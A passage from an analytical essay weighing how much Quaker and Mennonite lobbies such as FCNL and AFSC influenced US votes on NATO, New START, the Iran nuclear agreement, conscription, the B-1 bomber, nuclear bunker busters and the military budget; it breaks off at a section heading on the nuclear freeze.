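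A president who wanted to test would probably veto a stand-alone bill like the RESTRAIN Act, so opponents of testing have a better chance with the annual spending bills. If Cortright is right about the 18 months, the government would probably need money from at least one new appropriations bill before it could test in Nevada, and a clause in that bill could block the test without repealing or ratifying anything. FCNL and its allies would then have to win the clause again the following year.

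## Senate votes on NATO, New START and the Iran nuclear agreement

FCNL lost heavily in 1949, when it opposed the treaty that created NATO. It was on the winning side in 2010, when the Senate approved New START, and in 2015, when the Iran nuclear agreement survived a challenge in Congress. FCNL had more staff and better connections by then, but how many senators it needed and how many already leaned its way mattered more.

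### Opposing NATO in 1949

The United States and 11 other countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty on 4 April 1949, promising to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. Barbara Grant Nnoka, who worked for Raymond Wilson at FCNL at the time, recalls in Friends Journal's *Courage Then and Now* that the lobby campaigned against the treaty.

In 1947 and 1948 Nnoka had watched Friends from all over the country come to Washington to lobby against universal military training. Conscription had always mattered to the peace churches, but NATO was new to them. Few Quakers came to FCNL's annual meeting in 1949, and Nnoka thought even those who did weren't really persuaded that FCNL should run a major campaign against the treaty. Wilson went ahead anyway and told Nnoka that the two of them would write the case against it.

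Nnoka was "still a pretty conventional political thinker" and had doubts. She took the manuscript to Elton Atwater, who taught history at George Washington University, and asked whether it made sense or whether people would laugh at them. The finished 32-page pamphlet had 22 questions and answers, which covered the arms trade and world disarmament as well as the treaty. FCNL printed a copy for every senator and tried to sell more to Quaker meetings at 25 cents each. Nnoka also coached Henry Cadbury, a Harvard biblical scholar who chaired AFSC, to testify for FCNL before the Foreign Relations Committee.

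Others besides FCNL opposed the treaty. The committee held 16 days of hearings and heard a large group of private witnesses in favour and a similar group against, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of the North Atlantic Treaty and Subsequent Accessions*. The senators who opposed it weren't pacifists. Forrest Donnell of Missouri and Arthur Watkins of Utah feared that it would weaken Congress's power to decide on war. Robert Taft of Ohio objected to arming western Europe at American expense. In a speech reprinted by Teaching American History as *Speech on the North Atlantic Treaty*, Taft said he would have been glad to warn Russia that an attack there meant war with the United States, adding, "I believe that would be a deterrent to war".

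The campaign also started too late. Leading senators had helped the Truman administration shape the treaty, and the committee approved it 13 to 0. The opponents' best result on the floor was for a reservation stating that the treaty obliged nobody to supply arms, which was defeated 74 to 21. On 21 July the Senate approved the treaty 82 to 13, leaving the opponents 19 votes short of the 32 they needed to block it.

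Many people would say FCNL deserved to lose. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the committee that security depended on "stopping war before it can start". On the day of the vote, Senator Matthew Neely of West Virginia listed the countries the Soviet Union had annexed and hoped its rulers would see the treaty as "a solemn warning", according to the Congressional Record (1949). The argument was that an aggressor can defeat weak countries one at a time, but will hesitate if attacking any of them means fighting all of them and the United States. If that's right, a Quaker victory in 1949 would have made war more likely.

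The Soviet Union never attacked a NATO member. This fits the supporters' predictions well, but it doesn't prove that the alliance deterred an attack, because nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked western Europe. The sceptics were right about the burden on the United States. When a senator asked whether the country would have to station large numbers of troops in Europe, Acheson answered "a clear and absolute 'No'", but in 1951 Truman sent four more divisions. A pacifist can also reply that a single failure of a peace based on nuclear threats could be catastrophic. On the evidence so far, though, the case for deterrence looks stronger than FCNL's. Nnoka, looking back near the age of 80, thought that she and Wilson never had a chance but were "right to try", which defends the pamphlet as an act of witness.

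### Who won the votes for New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed on-site inspections to resume, which had ended when an earlier treaty expired in December 2009. FCNL says it "directs the advocacy that leads the Senate to ratify" the treaty. It also says that senators, constituents and the White House planned much of their work around its lists of undecided legislators.

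Other groups describe the campaign differently. Ploughshares Fund's *Senate Approves New START Treaty* (2010) claims "a key role" for the foundation, which brought together more than fifty experts in January 2010 to agree on a strategy. Council for a Livable World's *New Start Treaty* (2010) presents the arms control groups as a united team and doesn't name FCNL, though it mentions that two Senate staff members thanked the Council's John Isaacs for its fact sheets. It also says that the administration and the arms control groups traded information on how senators were leaning, so each estimate had two sources. FCNL's lists were probably useful, but they can't have been the only ones.

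David Culp, FCNL's lobbyist on the treaty, gave much of the credit to Catholics, calling them "the most active and most important faith-based group working on this" in a Catholic News Service report carried by the Jesuit magazine America. Thirty bishops contacted senators during 2010, far more than on most legislation, and the National Association of Evangelicals also supported the treaty. Lobbyists tend to be generous to their allies, but Culp's remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that FCNL directed the campaign. Two White House staff members told the news service that they had considered religious people's views when planning how to approach undecided senators, which suggests some influence, though not a great deal.

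The administration and the military mattered more than any of these groups. By the autumn, the Senate had held more than 20 hearings and briefings on New START, and officials had answered 1,000 questions from senators, according to Arms Control Association's *Case for New START Builds; Skeptics Miss the Mark*. Seven former commanders of US strategic forces endorsed the treaty. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in support of it in the last days of the debate. Republicans who worried about looking weak could cite his letter to defend a vote for the treaty, which they could not do with a letter from Quakers.

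Even the Council for a Livable World, which had its own role to promote, first credited the administration, the armed forces and Senators John Kerry and Richard Lugar for the Senate's approval of New START. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, listed the White House, cabinet secretaries, senators and retired officials as deserving recognition, but no group that lobbied for the treaty.

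The best evidence of FCNL's influence on the New START vote is where it sent people. Joe Volk, then its head, toured Maine, where both Republican senators, Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe, were undecided. Three Maine newspapers endorsed the treaty around the time of his visit, according to Ploughshares Fund's *Friends Committee on National Legislation On the Road to Push New START*. Culp worked in Alaska, home of the undecided Republican Lisa Murkowski, and in Kentucky, home of the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell. Collins, Snowe and Murkowski voted for the treaty, and McConnell voted against it. FCNL was therefore lobbying senators whose votes were in doubt, which the record does not show for the 1992 test moratorium.

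Even so, those three votes didn't decide the outcome. On 22 December, 97 senators voted, 71 for and 26 against. The treaty needed two thirds of them, or 65 votes, so it had six to spare. (Krepon gives the margin as five, which is one too few.) Even if FCNL alone persuaded Collins, Snowe and Murkowski, and all three would otherwise have voted no, the treaty would still have passed by 68 to 29.

Delay was the greater danger to New START. Collina's *Obama Pushes for Vote on New START* reports that the treaty needed nine Republican votes in a full Senate in December, but would need 14 once the senators elected in November took their seats. Only 13 Republicans voted for it, and three of them, Robert Bennett, Judd Gregg and George Voinovich, were about to leave the Senate. The report in *America* credits the Catholic effort with helping to keep the vote from slipping into 2011. If it did help,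 that probably mattered more than winning over one or two senators. But Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, controlled the schedule, and Obama was already insisting on a vote that year.

### The price of New START and its expiry

Jon Kyl of Arizona, the Republican whip (deputy leader), had organized the defeat of the test ban treaty in 1999. During the debate over New START, he asked for more money for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains and builds nuclear warheads. Administration officials met or talked with him or his staff at least 30 times. In May 2010 the White House promised to spend $80 billion on the agency over ten years, $10 billion more than the baseline, along with $100 billion to upgrade the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the warheads. In November three officials, including the general in charge of US strategic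 forces, flew to Arizona to tell Kyl that the agency would now get $85 billion. Four days later he said there wasn't enough time for a vote that year, and in December he voted against New START.

Disarmament campaigners to the left of the main arms control groups thought this was a bad deal. Lichterman (2011), in *The START Treaty and US Disarmament Discourse*, argued that new rules for counting warheads let both countries claim larger cuts than they were making, while the Senate obtained commitments in return that would preserve an American arsenal "of world-destroying size". Lichterman also accused arms control groups of keeping quiet about these commitments while they campaigned for the treaty.

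The charge has some merit. Neither Ploughshares nor the Council for a Livable World mentioned the extra money when they celebrated the vote. But Collina set out the figures in the Arms Control Association's magazine, and Krepon wrote that the deal-making had "shored up the nuclear labs".

The usual reply, that the treaty wouldn't have passed without the money, is probably true. With 97 senators present, the treaty needed seven Republican votes in addition to the 58 from Democrats and their independent allies. Lugar and the defence secretary, Robert Gates, both said that the Senate was unlikely to get modernization without the treaty. The money didn't win over Kyl, but it may have helped with others. Bob Corker of Tennessee, for instance, voted yes after he and Kyl said in a November memo that the new budget plan met only some of their concerns. It's less clear how much of the spending the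 treaty caused. The administration had asked for a 10 percent increase in February, before it signed the treaty, but it was already talking to Kyl by then. Pacifists who supported the limits were on the same side as people who wanted a larger weapons budget, as in 1993, when the weapons laboratories received guaranteed funding in return for an end to testing.

New START's limits lasted 15 years. The two countries used the only extension the treaty allowed in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped complying with the rules on inspections and notifications, but it promised to stay within the treaty's central limits. The US government had "high confidence" that Russia hadn't exceeded them on any large scale, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control* quotes Trump as saying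 of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires," and promising a better agreement.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left no legal limit on either country's arsenal. The next day a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, blamed this on Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* predicts that members of Congress and defence contractors will press Trump for a larger arsenal. Lichterman's complaint is harder to dismiss now that the treaty has expired, because the weapons and factories that the government promised in 2010 will last for decades. But the treaty did limit both arsenals for 15 years, and for much of that time inspectors could check that each side was complying.

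### The Iran agreement and the blocking minority

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and accept close inspection in return for relief from economic sanctions. Obama didn't submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. A law passed that May gave Congress a period to reject it by passing a resolution of disapproval. Obama could veto the resolution, so the agreement's supporters needed only 34 senators or 146 representatives to prevent an override. According to the Council for a Livable World's *The Iran Deal* (2015), the agreement would have failed if it had needed a two-thirds Senate vote as a treaty, or majority approval in both houses.

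FCNL can't take credit for this favourable rule. In March it had signed a letter urging senators to reject an earlier version of the law (Common Dreams, *Fifty Pro-Diplomacy Organizations Urge Senate to Reject Dangerous Iran Legislation*, 2015). The 50 groups feared that the law would help Congress block an agreement. They would have preferred no vote, and Obama could have suspended many of the sanctions without one. But once Congress insisted on a vote, the rule strongly favoured their side.

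By 8 September, 42 senators had declared their support. That was also enough for a filibuster, since the Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on most measures and 41 senators can prevent a final vote. Two days later the motion to end debate failed by 58 to 42, so the resolution never reached Obama.

| Senate vote | Senators on FCNL's side | Number needed | Switches needed to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
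| North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | 13 of 95 | 32 to block | 19 |
| New START, 2010 | 71 of 97 | 65 to approve | 7 |
| Iran agreement, filibuster | 42 of 100 | 41 to block | 2 |
| Iran agreement, veto override (never held) | 42 of 100 | 34 to block | 9 |

A small lobby benefits when it needs only a blocking minority, because it can win without converting its opponents. All 54 Republican senators opposed the Iran agreement. If it had been a treaty, it would have needed at least 21 of their votes, even with the whole Democratic caucus in favour. To sustain a veto, supporters needed only 34 of the caucus's 46 senators, whose offices FCNL already knew well. They could concentrate on giving wavering allies good arguments and evidence of support at home, the sort of help that Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to provide. The opponents had an advertising budget of more than $20 million, but they needed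 two thirds of both houses to override a veto. On arms treaties and weapons bans, the two-thirds rule usually works against FCNL.

FCNL began campaigning against a war with Iran in late 2006, and Volk visited the country with a delegation of religious leaders in February 2007, according to Ploughshares Fund's *Faith-Based Organizations, Advocacy and The Iran Negotiations*. FCNL (2016) counts more than 400 lobbying visits by its staff and volunteers in the two years before the Iran vote, and more than 350 opinion articles and letters in newspapers. During the August recess, its lobbyist Kate Gould helped bring activists to more than 50 meetings with legislators in their home areas. She also organized a letter to Congress from 53 Christian leaders.

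The outside testimony is better here than for New START. In a CQ Roll Call profile republished by FCNL (2016), people closely involved in the campaign described Gould as a critical player behind the scenes. One of them, Joy Drucker, a consultant working with the White House and nonprofit groups to round up votes, said that few advocates could match Gould's skill at bringing local supporters' voices to Washington. Drucker was an ally, but she was well placed to compare FCNL with the other groups.

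But the campaign was much larger than FCNL. Obama spoke or met with more than 120 members of Congress, and cabinet officials briefed more than 220. Outside groups met every week at the Washington office of Ploughshares, which paid many of them and had spent $11 million on the issue over six years, according to *Lobbying Fight Over Iran Nuclear Deal Centers on Democrats* (Davis, 2015). FCNL was one of the groups it paid. The grants don't seem to have changed FCNL's position, since a pacifist lobby was unlikely to oppose a diplomatic settlement, but they make it harder to separate FCNL's influence from its funder's. The Weekly Standard's *Ploughshares and the Iran Deal Echo Chamber* attacked the whole network for repeating the White House's arguments, but also doubted that the network had mattered much, because presidents usually get their way in foreign affairs.

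The vote count gives some support to that doubt. To override a veto, opponents needed nine more senators to change sides, and they also had to win an override vote in the House. There, 162 members voted for the agreement on 11 September, 16 more than were needed to sustain a veto. FCNL would have had to hold many votes by itself to save the agreement. The filibuster was much closer. If FCNL kept just two senators from switching sides, it spared Obama from having to use his veto, which was a real achievement, though smaller than saving the agreement.

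### What became of the Iran agreement

The agreement worked at first. In January 2016 international inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out its initial commitments, including removing two thirds of its uranium-enrichment centrifuges and shipping tons of enriched uranium abroad. Ploughshares Fund warned that plans for military action would return if the next president abandoned the agreement.

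Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. Joe Biden's attempts to revive the agreement failed. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and United Nations sanctions returned that September. The United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

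The support of a third of the Senate had been enough to protect the Iran agreement from Congress, but President Trump could later withdraw without a vote. Some Republican support in 2015 might have made withdrawal harder for him, but the rule had given the agreement's supporters little reason to seek it. Making the agreement a treaty wouldn't necessarily have prevented withdrawal, since George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate.

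## Conscription, weapons programmes and the military budget

The peace churches first lobbied Congress on behalf of their own members. Later they asked it to reject compulsory training for every young man, cancel particular weapons and spend much less on the military. These small churches mostly won their modest requests and lost their ambitious ones. But they were on the winning side against the compulsory training plan, which was very large, and they have failed for more than fifty years to get a tax bill passed that would cost the Pentagon nothing.

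### An exemption for objectors

In June 1940 Senator Edward Burke of Nebraska and Representative James Wadsworth of New York introduced a bill for America's first peacetime draft. Like the draft law of the First World War, it excused only members of a "well-recognized religious sect" whose creed forbade fighting. It also offered objectors no alternative service, a gap that had caused serious problems in the First World War, according to Civilian Public Service's *The Burke-Wadsworth Bill*.

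The three churches, the American Civil Liberties Union, the War Resisters League and others lobbied against this wording all summer. Eshleman notes that Paul French of AFSC did the most to lead the churches' effort. According to Anabaptist World's *A win-win in wartime*, the churches had worked and lobbied for five years before Franklin Roosevelt signed the law that September.

The churches got most of what they wanted. Congress dropped the membership test and let men who refused every kind of military duty do "work of national importance under civilian direction". The lobbyists had also wanted the Department of Justice to decide who was a genuine objector, but Congress gave that job to local draft boards.

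The government gave up little with these concessions. About 12,000 men did the civilian work during the war, while the draft took some ten million. The churches also agreed to run most of the work camps and pay much of the cost. No other group lobbying on the bill could offer that, so the churches have a stronger claim to credit for the provision for civilian work than for the broader definition of an objector. The draft still went ahead, and the exemption covered only religious objectors, so it didn't help the secular pacifists who had lobbied beside the churches.

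### Military training for every young man

From 1945 Harry Truman repeatedly asked Congress for universal military training, which would have put all young men through a course in peacetime and then into the reserves. General George Marshall wanted the course to last a year. By 1951 the Pentagon had cut it to six months, followed by seven and a half years in the reserves or the National Guard. Congress approved that plan in principle but would have to pass a second law to start it.

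The second bill reached the House floor in early 1952. Carl Vinson of Georgia, who was managing it, tried to save it with an amendment that would delay training until the draft ended and let the plan expire in 1958. Dewey Short, a Missouri Republican, replied that supporters had always said training must begin at once, and called the amendment "just a sop to get a few votes". The House adopted the amendment by 126 to 19, then sent the bill back to committee by 236 to 162, which in practice killed it. The Harvard Crimson reported that Senate leaders might take the bill up anyway, but it did not become law.

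A history on FCNL's website credits Quakers with leading the push against compulsory training and says a decade-long campaign defeated it in the House in 1952 and again in 1955. A separate FCNL list of achievements describes an eight-year campaign that ended in 1952. FCNL is the only source for the 1955 House defeat, which was less clear-cut than the first because Congress passed a Reserve Forces Act that August. The act enlarged the reserves without putting every young man through training, so Eisenhower got part of what he wanted.

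Time magazine's report of the 1952 vote doesn't mention any church lobby. It blames the Pentagon for weakening its own proposal until the case for it made no sense, and adds that the Korean War draft had already taken nearly all the young men the scheme would have trained. Time strongly favoured universal training, so it had a reason to blame the Pentagon rather than the idea. But Short's speech supports Time's account, since he attacked the bill's inconsistency rather than the morality of conscription.

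FCNL also had many allies. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1947 that opposition to the bill had come "chiefly from educators and clergymen". *Universal Military Training*, a thesis on the debate, adds labour and civilian experts who thought mass training unnecessary for modern war. Farm organizations such as the National Grange also opposed the bill. Any of these groups could reach more voters than the Quakers could. To reverse the 1952 result, 37 members would have had to change sides, and nobody has shown that FCNL swayed nearly that many.

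FCNL's earlier work may have mattered more. In 1947, while the Army was hurrying to get universal training through Congress before the 1948 elections, Friends from all over the country came to Washington to lobby against it. The opponents won a delay, and by the time the House voted in 1952, the Korean War had made the plan much harder to defend. The unions and teachers' groups that opposed the plan had other business in Congress, but FCNL had grown out of opposition to conscription and could work on it every year, so it probably made the opposition steadier, though not much larger.

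The opponents of universal training had one big advantage because they only had to stop Congress from acting. But they didn't end the ordinary draft, which Congress had revived in 1948 and which continued, with one short lapse, until 1973.

### The B-1 bomber

Weapons are harder to stop once the government has started paying for them. In the early 1970s the Air Force wanted a new bomber, the B-1, to replace its B-52s. AFSC and Clergy and Laity Concerned, an interfaith group from the anti-Vietnam War movement, jointly led a national campaign against it. They called it a "peace conversion" campaign because they also wanted to convert arms factories to civilian production, according to Boston College's *Stop the B-1 Bomber National Peace Conversion Campaign, 1969-1976*. The conversion goal gave them something to say to workers who feared for their jobs.

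In June 1976 Jimmy Carter, then running for president, told the Democratic Party's platform committee that the B-1 bomber was wasteful and that Congress should not fund it. The campaigners worried that he would back down after winning, so on 18 December they held a ten-hour vigil near his home in Plains, Georgia. More than sixty Quakers had signed up. A staff member who helped organize it recalls in AFSC's *I was a Staff Member* that the town had no permit form, so the mayor let them type their own. Carter came over and shook everyone's hand, and his mother took a candle and joined them for the last hour. In February 1977 the campaign held more than 165 demonstrations on a single day. Carter cancelled production of the B-1 on 30 June.

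The staff member calls the vigil's effect on Carter's decisions "partial", an unusually modest claim. The University of Delaware's *The B-1 Bomber*, a teaching case for political science students, gives the campaign as a whole much more credit. It quotes an unnamed observer who doubted that the bomber would have become an issue without the campaigners, and who thought they had persuaded Carter to oppose it before he knew much about it. This is plausible, because a well-prepared group can influence a candidate's position on a single aircraft. But the case is meant to illustrate pluralism, the theory that competing groups keep one another in check, and a small Quaker body beating a giant contractor suits that purpose well.

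Others had also argued against the bomber. Early in 1976 the Brookings Institution published a book that urged the Pentagon to save up to $15 billion by building a different aircraft to launch cruise missiles from a distance. Senator William Proxmire and Representative Jonathan Bingham had long criticized the B-1's cost, according to Time's *Carter's Big Decision*. When Carter cancelled the B-1, he said recent progress on cruise missiles had made such an expensive bomber unnecessary. His reasoning was much closer to the Brookings argument than to the Quaker one. He then bought a new nuclear cruise missile to make up for the loss.

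The Air Force's attitude to the B-1 may have mattered most. Responsible Statecraft's *When Carter killed the B-1 Bomber* is by a former peace lobbyist who later oversaw national security budgets in Bill Clinton's White House. He argues that an armed service, a contractor and the contractor's friends in Congress can normally protect a weapon, which becomes vulnerable only when one of the three loses interest. He says the Air Force had a shrinking budget and wanted its F-15 and F-16 fighters more than the B-1. He remembers peace lobbyists on one side of the door to the House chamber and uniformed Air Force lobbyists on the other, both asking members to vote against the bomber.

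Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* (2006) partly disagrees. It calls the cancellation a blow to the Air Force and says the service's leaders had tried to change Carter's mind. Both accounts say the Air Force didn't fight the decision once Carter had made it.

The House supported Carter by only 202 votes to 199, so he would have lost if two of his supporters had switched sides. A campaign that could organize 165 demonstrations in one day may well have kept two members on his side, which makes this vote stronger evidence of a Quaker-led effect than most of the nuclear votes. But the Air Force's lobbyists could just as easily have kept those two members, and without their help the campaign would very likely have lost.

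### How the B-1 came back

The House vote didn't end the programme. Congress provided more than $400 million for further research, and the Air Force went on flying the four prototypes in case the country needed the bomber later. In 1980 Ronald Reagan cited the cancellation as proof that Carter was weak on defence. Congress, which had also become more hawkish, voted that year to fund a new long-range combat aircraft.

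In October 1981 Reagan announced that the Air Force would buy 100 B-1s and 132 of the new B-2 stealth bombers. The last B-1 arrived in May 1988. The delay had even improved the aircraft, since the new version was only a tenth as visible to radar as the old one. The B-1 no longer carries nuclear weapons, but it fought in Afghanistan and Iraq. In September 2026 a general announced that the Air Force would keep it flying longer than planned (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force to extend service of B-1, B-2 bombers, official says*).

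The campaign did have some lasting effect. Gerald Ford had planned to buy 244 B-1s, and the Air Force received 100. But some of the difference arose because Reagan also spent money on another bomber, the B-2.

### The bunker buster and the replacement warhead

In 2002 George W. Bush's administration asked for money to study the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a nuclear bomb that would destroy deep bunkers by burrowing into the ground before exploding. Congress agreed at first, then halved the funding, then refused it. Congressional Research Service (2005) gives the early figures. The later figures are for a new bomb with the same purpose, which Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype* describes.

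| Fiscal year | Money from Congress for a nuclear bunker buster |
|---|---|
| 2003 | $15.0 million |
| 2004 | $7.5 million |
| 2005 | None |
| 2006 | None in the Energy Department's budget |
| 2025 | $39 million, for the Air Force's part of a new design |
| 2026 | $57 million, for the Air Force's part of a new design |

David Hobson, an Ohio Republican, was most responsible for the refusals. He chaired the House subcommittee that funds nuclear warheads, so he could leave the study out of the energy and water bill and insist on leaving it out in negotiations with the Senate. The Senate wanted to fund the study in 2005, but in October its chief negotiator, Pete Domenici, announced that there would be no money because the nuclear weapons agency had dropped its request. Boese's *Congress Cuts Nuclear Bunker Buster Again* points out that the agency itself said only that it supported renaming the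 programme. Hobson didn't trust the Pentagon to give up, and said he would watch the defence bill in case officials tried to "go around me".

Council for a Livable World's *Legislative Achievements* credits the Council and the politicians it helped to elect with helping to stop the bunker buster. History News Network's *Why Bush Abandoned the Plan for New Nukes* credits Congress and disarmament groups in general. Carnegie Endowment (2005) agrees that public interest groups, former military officers and weapons designers campaigned against the weapon, but gives much of the credit to Hobson, who studied the administration's case in detail and didn't believe it. FCNL doesn't include the bunker buster in either of its published lists of achievements, although both lists claim credit generously elsewhere. The peace churches may have helped to supply Hobson with arguments, but the retired weapons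 designers were better qualified to do so.

The sum at stake in 2005 was also tiny. The Energy Department had asked for $4 million, less than a tenth of one percent of the $6.4 billion that the same bill gave to nuclear weapons. Unlike the B-1, the study had no workforce spread across dozens of states. Hobson was not a pacifist, and his bill almost tripled the money for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a plan to rebuild ageing warheads with new components, from the $9 million requested to $25 million. Congress required the designers to stay within what past nuclear tests had proved, so that nobody could use a new warhead as a reason to resume testing.

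Congress later eliminated funding for the replacement warhead too, in the fiscal 2008 budget. The Council for a Livable World also claims some credit for this, and FCNL again doesn't list it. The United States never built that warhead, but it is now developing another new one, the W93, for its submarine missiles.

The bunker buster stayed cancelled for about 17 years. *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades* (Trevithick, 2026) dates work on its successor to at least 2022. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $77.1 million for a bomb called the B94, which is probably the same weapon. Earlier that year, an official had said the new bunker buster would ensure that enemies could not put their "most valued assets" out of reach, which was much the same case the Bush administration had made for the old one.

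Plans for weapons factories have followed a similar course. In 2005 Congress refused $7.7 million for a plant to make plutonium cores for warheads. FCNL says its lobbyists and supporters helped end funding in 2012 for another nuclear weapons plant, in New Mexico, but the Obama administration had already proposed postponing that plant to save money. The government now plans to make plutonium cores at two sites, in New Mexico and South Carolina.

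A cancelled weapon usually returns in some form if the military still wants something to do the same job. The B-1 came back after a little over four years because the prototypes and the contractor were ready and a presidential candidate had backed it. The bunker buster took 17 years, perhaps because it had never been more than a study. The United States kept an older nuclear bunker buster, the B61-11, the whole time, so Congress stopped only the work on a new one. The delay is still worthwhile for people who think such bombs make nuclear war more likely, but a lobby that wants to keep a weapon cancelled has to notice when it is proposed again under another name.

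### The total budget

FCNL and the Mennonite office have also called for lower military spending overall, but with little success. The United States spent roughly $80 billion on defence in 1968, when the Mennonite office opened, about $230 billion in 1984 and nearly $700 billion in 2010, though much of the increase is inflation. Adjusted for inflation, spending fell substantially after Vietnam, after the Cold War and as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down, but the ends of those wars can explain the cuts without any influence from the church lobbies.

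FCNL acknowledges "decades of increases in military spending" and says that its work in those years made room for the public to discuss cuts and alternatives. As FCNL describes it, this work is closer to witness than to lobbying. The one specific win it claims is helping to block an $18 billion increase in 2016, about 3 percent of the military budget at the time. That was a large sum by the standards of any other campaign in this field, but blocking the increase did not cut existing spending.

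In 1984 Delton Franz asked for a freeze in military spending, although the Mennonite office really wanted a cut. The choice looks shrewd in hindsight, because a freeze was close to what a majority in Congress would accept. From fiscal 1985 to 1989 Congress gave the Pentagon between about $280 billion and $290 billion a year, a roughly flat budget that shrank after inflation. But most members who voted to hold the budget down were worried about the federal deficit, and they would probably have done so without any Mennonite lobbying. Asking for a freeze gave the office something to discuss with these members, but it's hard to show that the request saved any money.

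The latest budget request is the furthest yet from what the churches want. Donald Trump asked for $1.45 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026 (Arms Control Today, *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*). Part of this depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said in November that Congress had run out of time for reconciliation and that the final figure would probably be nearer $1 trillion (Beinart 2026, *Coons*).

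If Coons is right, opponents of military spending will be able to say that Congress cut the request by about $450 billion. That would be misleading, because the budget would still be enormous. The Senate Appropriations Committee's own defence bill comes to $1.07 trillion, excluding nuclear warheads and military construction, which Congress funds in other bills. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the proposal the largest annual defence investment of its kind in American history, even after inflation, but adds that it is only 3.22 percent of the economy, well below the Cold War average. That is a fair point about what the country can afford, but the churches object to the weapons themselves, and a richer country can buy more of them with a smaller share of its income.

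Spending on nuclear weapons has grown even faster. The Energy Department's weapons budget was $6.4 billion in the year Hobson stopped the bunker buster and $24.2 billion in fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for $27.4 billion for 2027, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026). Some of the growth came from the money promised to win votes for New START. Over those two decades, arms control groups opposed individual weapons, sometimes successfully, while the total weapons budget nearly quadrupled in nominal terms.

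### The Peace Tax Fund

Some Quakers and Mennonites think that paying for a war is little different from fighting in it. In 1972 Ronald Dellums, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to create a World Peace Tax Fund for them. Objectors would pay their full income tax, but the Treasury would put the part that normally goes to the military into the fund, to be used for peaceful purposes. Quakers took up the idea, and Friends Journal (1978) announced a write-in campaign on conscience and war taxes. Later sponsors, notably John Lewis of Georgia, reintroduced the bill as the Religious Freedom Peace Tax Fund Act. It has never reached a floor vote in either house.

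The bill would not reduce military spending. If objectors paid $100 million into the fund, the government could spend it on school meals and buy weapons with the $100 million from other taxpayers that would otherwise have paid for the meals. Some pacifists dislike the bill because it would ease their consciences without taking anything away from the military. Its practical effect would be smaller than that of the exemption the churches won in 1940, which at least kept men out of the army.

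The size of a request seems to matter less than what happens when Congress does nothing. The Peace Tax Fund bill has not passed, though it asks for much less than the opponents of universal military training did when they won. Universal training could not begin without a new law, so its opponents won every time Congress failed to agree. The Peace Tax Fund needs Congress to act, and so does any attempt to shrink the military budget. When Congress can't agree on a defence bill, it normally continues funding at about the previous year's level, as it did for all of fiscal 2025. The churches also needed Congress to act in 1940, but the draft bill was going to pass anyway and they only had to change a paragraph of it.

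The Peace Tax Fund would also set an awkward precedent. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against Edwin Lee, an Amish employer who had refused on religious grounds to pay Social Security taxes. The court reasoned that if Lee could refuse, people who thought war a sin could withhold the military's share of their income tax, and that the tax system could not work if every denomination did this. Congress could still create an exemption, but legislators have good reason to worry that other groups would then ask for their own. They also have little to gain from an exemption, because the tax authorities can take the money from a pacifist's bank account. In 1940, by contrast, the government needed the churches' help to deal with thousands of men who would not obey military orders.

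## Small lobbies compared with mass movements

Quakers have also tried to change weapons policy through mass mobilization, by drawing large numbers of people into marches, petitions, ballot campaigns or civil disobedience. The biggest such effort they helped to start was the nuclear freeze of the early 1980s, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign began in small towns and ended in Congress, so it offers a good comparison between what a movement and a lobby can do.

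### AFSC and public opinion

The AFSC pamphlet *Speak Truth to Power* (1955) explains why the organization emphasized public education. It addresses power in three senses: the officials who decide on war or peace, the American people, and the idea of power itself. It calls the people "the final reservoir of power", whose values and expectations limit what officials can do. On this view, persuading a senator achieves little while most voters believe that only military strength can keep them safe.

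A study group wrote the pamphlet, the fourth that AFSC had commissioned since 1949. The first three recommended specific steps to reduce tension with the Soviet Union. Many people in and out of government agreed with such steps, but American policy kept moving the other way. The group concluded that the policy's premises were at fault, especially the belief that only violence or the threat of it could stop communism. AFSC's board approved the text to stimulate public discussion and not as an official statement, which probably let the group go further than a lobby's policy statement could.

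Ingle (1985), in *Speak Truth to Power*, a retrospective written thirty years after the pamphlet, puts its print run at only 25,000 and calls its immediate influence minimal, although The Progressive devoted much of an issue to it. Ingle adds that AFSC never published this kind of analysis again. *Hot pacifism and cold war* (2009), however, ranks the pamphlet among the most important pacifist statements of the twentieth century, and a bibliography of civil resistance says it influenced radical activists in the United States and Britain. Two of the 13 people who signed it, Clarence Pickett and Robert Gilmore, helped lead SANE two years later. (The civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin was also an author, but AFSC left his name off until 2010.) The pamphlet therefore seems to have influenced activists, but there is no sign that it persuaded the wider public it was meant for.

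### The Call and the first votes

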